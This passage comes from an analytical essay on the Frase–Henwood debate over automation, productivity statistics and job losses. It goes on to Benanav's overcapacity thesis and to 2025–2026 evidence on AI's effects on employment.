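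Frase still gave cheap labour as his reason, but he now put more weight on control, arguing that bosses also prefer machines that are more convenient and easier to control than workers. He illustrated this with a *New Yorker* story about Chinese businesspeople in Egypt. They complained that local women would work in factories only by day and usually left when they married, and that custom ruled out the dormitory housing used by Chinese factories. They also thought the men were lazy. One manufacturer therefore planned to mechanise to get as much as possible out of a short working day.

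It illustrates how control matters separately from wages, although it describes a plan rather than a result. Frase sided with the uncooperative workers. He feared mass replacement by machines less than a future in which a worker is "treated as if she *were* a machine, rather than being replaced by one".

Twelve days later, in *Robot Redux* (2015), Frase cited a *New York Times* investigation of Amazon's offices in which an employee said that good staff became "Amabots", at one with the system. He also discussed a *Washington Post* article warning that a $15 minimum wage could bring robots into restaurants. The economist Jared Bernstein had replied that keeping wages low to discourage automation would damage productivity growth. Frase agreed, but noted that Bernstein then rather undercut the point by arguing that higher wages would not reduce employment much.

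Frase ended by summarizing a paragraph from *The Economist* about the labour economist David Autor. In his summary, robots can't take your job, or they can but politicians won't let them, or they will but new jobs will appear. He thought all three claims missed the main question, which was whether the robots' owners or everybody else would benefit if the need for human labour can be reduced.

That question is about distribution, and productivity data can't resolve it. But the question is conditional, and Henwood disputed the condition.

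### Could Frase keep his 2011 forecast?

In his reply, Frase explains why automation was slow, and so concedes that it was. In October 2011 he had forecast rapid automation and technological unemployment for the foreseeable future. Part of this change is easy to excuse, because in 2011 he accepted that recent productivity growth had been good, and by 2015 the figures were much worse. But he had made a forecast, and four years is a reasonable first check on it.

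One way to defend Frase's argument is to separate what machines can do from what firms adopt. A machine that can flip burgers may exist for years before any restaurant buys one, because staff are cheap or the kitchen would have to be rebuilt. The machine affects productivity statistics only when a firm uses it. Frase could therefore hold that technology was advancing quickly in 2015 even though employers were not using much of it. He had already written in a 2011 review that businesses were in the early stages of using existing technology.

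This removes the contradiction between the cheap-labour argument and a belief in fast-improving machines, but it doesn't justify the forecast as he worded it. "Rapid automation" describes adoption, and machines displace workers only when firms use them. This leaves a conditional claim, that firms will automate much more if labour becomes expensive or hard to control. That claim is better supported than the forecast, but slow productivity growth can no longer refute it, so it needs other tests, such as what happens when minimum wages rise.

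If cheap labour holds back automation, as Frase replied, the concern is bad jobs rather than mass unemployment. Henwood had described much the same thing in 1996, when he predicted a growing number of badly paid service jobs. Frase's theory also predicts the result of Henwood's first test, because firms with cheap labour should hire more people for a given amount of output. The two men's views were fairly close, and they mainly disagreed about why firms did not invest.

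### Low wages or payouts to shareholders?

Frase's and Henwood's proposed causes should have different observable effects. If low wages are the problem, raising them should lead firms to buy more machines even if payouts to shareholders stay the same, and automation should lag most where labour is cheapest. If payouts are the problem, limiting them should raise investment even if wages stay low, and companies under pressure from shareholders should invest less than similar companies that aren't.

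Neither man ran these comparisons. Later studies of minimum wages and robots support the first prediction, at least in factories. The argument for the second relies mostly on the history of big American companies. ProMarket's *Creating a robust economy requires a corporate governance policy response* (2025) describes a shift from "retain-and-reinvest" to "downsize-and-distribute", and attributes it to a rule that made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. Among 216 large companies listed since 1981, dividends were about half of net income at both the start and end of the period, so any increase in the proportion of income paid out must have come from buybacks.

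But a company may return cash to shareholders because it has no better use for it. Mother Jones' *Stock Buybacks Are a Symptom, Not a Disease* argues that firms invest when they expect a good return, so the payout thesis reverses cause and effect. If that is right, the payouts Henwood blames may partly result from the cheap labour Frase blames. Cheap labour lowers the return on labour-saving machines, so companies don't buy them and give the money to shareholders instead. Both causes could also be real and independent of each other.

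Weak demand complicates the choice, because it would produce low pay and low investment together even if neither caused the other. A firm that can't sell more has little reason to expand, and high unemployment keeps wages down. Spence (2015), in *Automation, productivity, and growth*, made a version of this argument about the rich countries, which had taken on too much debt and had to pay it down. The Economic Policy Institute's *A high pressure economy can help boost productivity* found that weak private investment accounted for most of the weakness in productivity. It recommended lower unemployment, which would push up wages and give firms more reason to invest. This account combines Henwood's missing investment with Frase's missing wage pressure, and its remedy is full employment, which Frase had wanted in 2011.

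### What productivity figures can miss

Official statistics may be wrong. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, complained that they failed to capture what Silicon Valley produced. Yglesias replied that productivity by definition covers goods and services for sale, and that the joy of his son's smile isn't in GDP either. His reply answers the complaint about free online entertainment, but not about products whose improvements in quality statisticians have underestimated. To explain Henwood's figures, however, such errors would have to understate annual growth by 1.9 percentage points more than they did in the past, since a constant error would lower the old average too. The figure of 253,000 new jobs a month also came from counting jobs, which requires no estimate of quality.

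Lags are a more serious limitation. The economist Robert Solow joked in the 1980s that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Years later, as Yglesias recounts, Walmart and other big retailers learned to control their stock with computers, and productivity rose. According to the *'tech economics' directory* on the writer Gwern's website, such delays occur because companies have built their processes around human workers and must redesign those processes before they can use a new technology fully.

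In April 1996 Henwood could find almost no productivity growth outside manufacturing, although by Mishel's dating a boom averaging 3.3 per cent a year had already begun. The figures gave little warning of the boom, so slow growth in 2015 was poor evidence about 2025. The boom also counts against Rifkin, because unemployment was low and wages rose during it. One can defend a prediction about future automation by citing a lag, but a lag isn't evidence that machines are already causing unemployment.

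The average can also hide large job losses. Suppose an economy has 50 factory workers who each produce $40 of goods an hour and 50 service workers who each produce $20. Average output is $30 an hour. Over ten years, robots double output per factory worker, but the factories sell no more than before, so 25 people lose their jobs. They all find work in services, where each adds only $10 an hour because the shops and restaurants already have enough staff. Average output rises to $32.50, which is growth of only about 0.8 per cent a year, even though half the factory jobs have gone.

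Henwood's 1996 numbers, with 11 per cent growth in manufacturing and 1 per cent overall, follow the same general pattern, though they don't track where the displaced workers went. The effect also fits Frase's theory, since workers moving into services keep wages there down. But everyone in the example is still employed. Slow productivity growth is compatible with robots pushing many people into worse jobs, but much harder to reconcile with robots leaving them unemployed.

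## From the 2016 book to 2026: later critics and later evidence

Frase expanded his 2011 essay into a book, *Four Futures: Life After Capitalism*, published in 2016, the year after he replied to Henwood. In its first sentence, he names two spectres haunting the century, ecological catastrophe and automation. He takes full automation as his premise, as he did in the essay.

### The forecast behind the book

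According to *Pintaa syvemmältä*, a Finnish review in Kansan Uutiset, Frase cites research suggesting that nearly half of American jobs could soon disappear. This is presumably the Oxford Martin School's estimate of 47 per cent, which Baker converted into a rate of productivity growth. Such estimates vary widely. A later OECD study of its member countries put only 14 per cent of jobs at high risk and expected significant changes in another 32 per cent.

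Frase was more guarded when he talked about the book. He told Karlin, in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, that automation was a couple of centuries old. It had displaced workers from farms and then, with some help from outsourcing, from factories, and now service and professional jobs faced the same pressure. He didn't rule out that "we might turn the wheel one more time" and find everybody a new kind of work, but he was more interested in a world where that didn't happen.

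Frase's main claim was about ownership. He told Karlin that bosses and workers have always fought over how to divide the proceeds, but have also needed each other. If robots end the bosses' need for workers, workers lose the leverage that won them wages, and their income then depends on who owns the machines or on what the state redistributes. Frase wrote the chapter on rentism to express his disagreement with futurists who expect technology to bring leisure by itself.

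The reviews that the publisher chose to quote on its page for *Four Futures* praise the book as speculation. Frank Pasquale, in *Commonweal*, hoped it would inspire more "social science fiction". The most thorough attack on the book's premise came three years later, from a writer who liked Frase's politics.

### Benanav's arithmetic

In 2019 the economic historian Aaron Benanav published the first half of a long essay in New Left Review, and the next year he turned the essay into a book, *Automation and the Future of Work*. He called Frase's treatment of the four futures thoughtful and said he had more sympathy for left-wing automation theorists than for their critics. But he thought these theorists and the Silicon Valley futurists shared a mistaken account of why work was scarce.

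Benanav attributes four claims to these writers: machines are already causing technological unemployment; a largely automated society is close; such a society ought to free people but may ruin them, because most must work to live; and only a basic income can prevent the catastrophe. Frase only partly fits this description. He made the first claim in 2011, but he used full automation as an assumption, and he had always said that shorter hours could also prevent mass unemployment.

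Benanav accepts that labour's share of income had been falling for decades, that average pay had lagged behind productivity, and that median pay had lagged behind the average. Frase had written about the fall in labour's share in *Robots and Liberalism*, a December 2012 post which discussed Paul Krugman's suggestion that new technology was shifting income from workers to the owners of capital. Benanav blames slow economic growth, which leaves so many people looking for work that few can press for a raise.

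His argument starts from an identity that holds for any industry:

employment growth ≈ output growth − productivity growth

If car production grows by 3 per cent a year and productivity by 2 per cent, employment grows by 1 per cent. If productivity grows by 4 per cent instead, employment shrinks by 1 per cent. Job losses can therefore come from faster productivity growth or slower output growth, and Benanav uses French manufacturing to show which of the two caused them.

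| French manufacturing, average change per year | Output | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | +5.9% | +5.2% | +0.7% |
| Early 21st century | +0.9% | +2.7% | −1.7% |

(The last row is out by 0.1 because of rounding.) Productivity growth roughly halved, which on its own would have raised employment growth, but a five-percentage-point fall in output growth more than offset this. If output had kept growing at the old rate while productivity slowed, employment in French factories would have grown by about 3.2 per cent a year. It would have fallen by 4.3 per cent a year if output had slowed while productivity kept growing at its old rate.

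Benanav traces the slowdown in output to overcapacity. After the Second World War the United States shared its technology with Germany, Japan and other allies, whose factories soon competed with American ones. More countries followed. Crowded markets pushed down prices, which reduced profits, so firms invested less. They still had to raise productivity to keep their share of a market that was barely growing, so they cut jobs. World manufacturing output grew by 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, 3.0 per cent between 1980 and 2007, and 1.6 per cent from the 2008 crisis to 2014.

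No other sector took over as the main driver of growth. Displaced workers ended up in services, where French productivity rose by only 0.6 per cent a year between 2001 and 2017. Benanav therefore expects underemployment, with people stuck in poor and insecure jobs, instead of mass unemployment. Verso Books' *It's Not About NAFTA*, a short statement of the same case, adds that manufacturing's share of American jobs has been falling since the late 1960s, so the jobs crisis that people expect from computers began long before them.

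The French figures are strong evidence against the view that accelerating technology caused the loss of factory jobs. They are less conclusive about what did cause it, because the identity linking employment to output and productivity holds whatever the cause. Output and productivity also affect each other. Benanav notes that until the 1960s factory employment grew fastest in the industries that innovated fastest, because their prices fell and their sales rose quickly. By the same logic, slower innovation might have caused some of the slowdown in output. He points to depressed world prices as a sign of glut, but even without a glut, factory goods would become cheaper relative to other things because productivity grows faster in factories than in services.

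### Imports, robots and better computers

Frase had long held that technology was a bigger cause of factory job losses than outsourcing. He repeated this in his 2012 post on Foxconn, where he compared the decline of factory work to the earlier decline of farm work. He thought a return to either was about equally plausible and equally undesirable.

Many economists agreed. "Over the long haul, clearly automation's been much more important", the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz says in *The long-term jobs killer is not China* (2016). The blogger srconstantin (2016) summarises a much-cited calculation by researchers at Ball State University, who attributed 87.8 per cent of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth and 13.4 per cent to trade. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute used the same method for 2000 to 2003 and got 84 per cent for productivity and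 21 per cent for imports. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because other changes, such as rising demand at home, offset some of the losses.

This calculation is a more detailed version of Benanav's identity, but it gives the opposite impression because its baseline is different. The Ball State researchers in effect compared actual employment with what it would have been had productivity not grown at all. By that method, productivity growth accounts for more than the whole decline in French factory employment after 2000, since output was still rising. But productivity had grown almost twice as fast before 1973, when French factories were hiring. Frase is right that the factories would employ far more people if each worker still produced only as much as in 1970. That doesn't explain why technical progress stopped being compatible with rising factory employment, which is Benanav's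 question.

The American productivity figures are also suspect. The Upjohn Institute's *Susan Houseman's new working paper is lauded by Jared Bernstein* (2018) reports that Bernstein, who had argued about minimum wages and robots in 2015, endorses research by Houseman, the institute's vice president, disputing that automation caused the losses. Statisticians count improvements in computers as increases in output. If a factory assembles 1,000 computers this year and 1,000 much faster ones next year with the same staff, they record a large rise in output per worker, even though no machine has replaced anybody. An article from the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, explains that American factories may even be making fewer computers and semiconductors, because production has been moving to Asia.

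The distortion is large. Benanav reports official productivity growth of over 10 per cent a year in computers and electronics between 1987 and 2011, while growth in the rest of manufacturing fell to about 2 per cent. Output per hour across all manufacturing was lower in 2017 than in 2010. But the distortion also weakens one of his own arguments. He says offshoring can't be the main explanation because real manufacturing output more than doubled between 1970 and 2017 in the United States and several other rich countries, and the American part of that evidence comes from the statistics he calls inflated.

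Comparisons between countries also cast doubt on the claim that robots caused the loss of factory jobs. In Benanav's figures, manufacturing's share of employment fell from 22 to 8 per cent in the United States between 1970 and 2017, from 25 to 15 per cent in Japan and from 29 to 17 per cent in Germany. The number of factory jobs fell by about a third from its postwar peak in all three. Yet German and Japanese manufacturers use about 60 per cent more robots per worker than American ones, so more robots did not mean heavier losses. Benanav attributes this to robots helping a country's manufacturers take sales from foreign rivals. If so, robots can protect jobs in Germany and still reduce them worldwide, so the comparison can't settle their overall effect.

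Frase's best evidence in 2012 was that factory employment was falling even in China, the supposed destination of outsourced jobs. That claim was probably premature. In Benanav's account, Chinese state firms shed workers in the 1990s, manufacturing's share of employment recovered in the 2000s, and the new decline began only after 2013, from 19.3 to 17.5 per cent in four years. A month after Frase's post, the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2012) attacked the idea of a universal decline, pointing out that manufacturing was stable or growing as a share of GDP in China, Germany, Japan and several other countries. Its figures concern output, so they don't contradict a claim about jobs, but they do suggest that the collapse in American manufacturing had causes specific to the United States.

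Frase's ranking of technology above outsourcing is defensible across rich countries over half a century, but it is much weaker for the United States after 2000, the period his readers cared about most.

### What Frase keeps if Benanav is right

Frase's cheap-labour argument holds up well. Benanav writes that automation theorists explain slow productivity growth by weak demand or by the supply of low-wage workers, and that they understate the problem. The second explanation is Frase's, and the stagnation Benanav describes would supply those workers. Benanav also mentions that many European fast-food workers already work alongside touchscreens and often earn more than Americans do. He uses this to counter a scare about minimum wages, but Frase would predict it too.

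In *High Tide Socialism in Low Tide Times*, Frase (2018) described the economy since 2008 in similar terms, as a crisis of weak labour in which low wages and lack of demand lead to stagnant growth, and his account didn't mention robots.

His case for separating income from work doesn't depend on them either. In April 2016, when some economists feared that a $15 minimum wage would destroy jobs or bring in burger-flipping machines, Frase replied that they might be right and that he hoped the policy *would* be dangerous. He argued that people needed more money, and that whether fast-food jobs should exist was a separate question. In a July 2018 post he still supported a basic income, for feminist reasons and because he wanted a society less centred on wage work, but only alongside expanded public services. He also listed Henwood among the critics who doubted forecasts of mass technological unemployment,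 and this time did not argue with him.

Stagnation makes Frase's programme harder to pay for. If a country took all its productivity growth as free time and kept output per person constant, a 35-hour week would shrink by nearly 14 hours in a decade at the 5.2 per cent annual growth of French manufacturing before 1973. At the 0.6 per cent of French services, it would shrink by two. Redistribution can still help, but it has to come mostly out of what the rich already have. Benanav thinks a basic income should not be the goal. His own proposal goes further and would break the link between profit and income as well as the one between work and income.

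Benanav accepted that past failures don't rule out a technological breakthrough. He cited the economist Wassily Leontief's observation that market economies depend on technology continuing to require human labour.

### Jobs and hiring in 2025 and 2026

Brynjolfsson thinks the breakthrough has started to show in the productivity statistics. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase", when the gains arrive after the usual lag. Brynjolfsson estimated growth of about 2.7 per cent for 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade.

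That would be a clear improvement on the figures Henwood used in 2015, but it is only slightly above the 2.3 per cent average from 1948 to 2007 and below the rate of the late-1990s boom. Brynjolfsson pointed to a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from 2025's payroll growth while output stayed strong, and he called this a decoupling of output from labour. But the United States has nearly 160 million payroll jobs, so the revision adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to output per worker, and one good year can't establish a trend.

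There was little sign of mass unemployment, and the unemployment rate was far below its level in 2011, when Frase made his forecast. If output keeps growing while payrolls barely grow, output has decoupled from employment in the narrow sense. But unemployment need not rise if the number of people who want work has also stopped growing.

Employers do blame AI for some job cuts. The Insider cites data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that AI was the leading reason employers gave in March 2026. Over the first quarter, however, it ranked fifth, cited for about 13 per cent of announced cuts.

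Companies' own explanations for layoffs are poor evidence. A February 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that many layoffs attributed to AI had other causes or were made in anticipation of what AI might do, and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained of "AI washing". Layoff counts can also understate AI's effect, because they leave out firms that only stop recruiting.

The best evidence of harm concerns entry-level workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to follow workers in occupations with different exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could affect their tasks. According to Fortune (2026), they had found by May 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the same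 researchers had found entry-level jobs increasing where AI assists people. The objection is fair, and it fits Acemoglu's distinction between labour-saving and labour-complementary technology.

Other researchers looked for the effect in unemployment figures and didn't find it. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calculates that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* compares the conflicting studies. Employment of older workers in the Stanford data barely changed with exposure, and the government survey behind the unemployment figures is too small to isolate young workers in each exposure group. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the fall began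 in 2022, too early for chatbots to be the main cause.

The findings may be compatible. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer but instead works in a café counts as an employed café worker, so the unemployment rate for programmers doesn't change. Such cases would fit both Frase's worry about bad jobs and Benanav's about underemployment. This remains a guess until someone tracks what happens to the people who were never hired.

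Meanwhile, machines have become far more capable than either man's argument required. In 2019 Benanav could still write that digital assistants answered questions and translated documents, but not well enough to work without human help. The research group METR measures models by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the models complete in half of attempts. That length was about one hour in March 2025, and it has been doubling in a matter of months.

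Low wages can't fully explain why such abilities have not put more people out of work. In Frase's checkout example, the machine cost $10 an hour, so an $8 cashier could undercut it. Software that does an hour's office work for a few cents is cheaper than any worker. The need to supervise the software can still protect the worker. If checking the output takes a fraction *s* of the time the job used to take, at the same wage *w*, the software saves money whenever its cost is below (1 − *s*)*w*. When the software is nearly free, this is almost always true unless *s* is close to 1.

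The economist Servaas Storm thinks hidden costs of this kind are large. He argues that AI's productivity gains will disappoint because people must monitor the tools and fix their errors, insecure code and "slop", which creates new tasks and jobs. These costs are real, but they should shrink as models get more reliable, and METR's results suggest that this is happening quickly.

### The argument on the left in 2026

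Some on the left still make a case like Henwood's. In *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse*, Scherer complains that even politicians who criticise AI assume it can transform the economy. He wants them to resist the industry's hype and prepare for a financial crash. But a crash would not show that AI can't replace workers, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

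*Jacobin* has stayed closer to Frase. Its May 2026 article *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* accepts that robots may weaken workers' bargaining power and that an economy without wages would soon run out of customers. But it argues that fear distracts from the fight for democratic control, and that states and worker-owned firms could use automation for public ends. One of its headings is the question of whom the robots work for, which is nearly the question Frase ended on in 2015.

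Its example is Japan Airlines, which is bringing humanoid robots to Haneda Airport to load cargo. The airline was short of staff because Japan has an ageing population and, at least until oil prices rose, had a growing number of tourists. Frase hoped that scarce labour would drive automation in this way, and it is the easiest case because few people need to lose a job. Standard Chartered is a harder case. The Insider reports that the bank expects to eliminate 8,000 support positions over four years, as its chief executive replaces what he called "low-skilled human capital" with technology. Those employees are not scarce, and they lack the bargaining power of the dockworkers of 1960, who could close a port.
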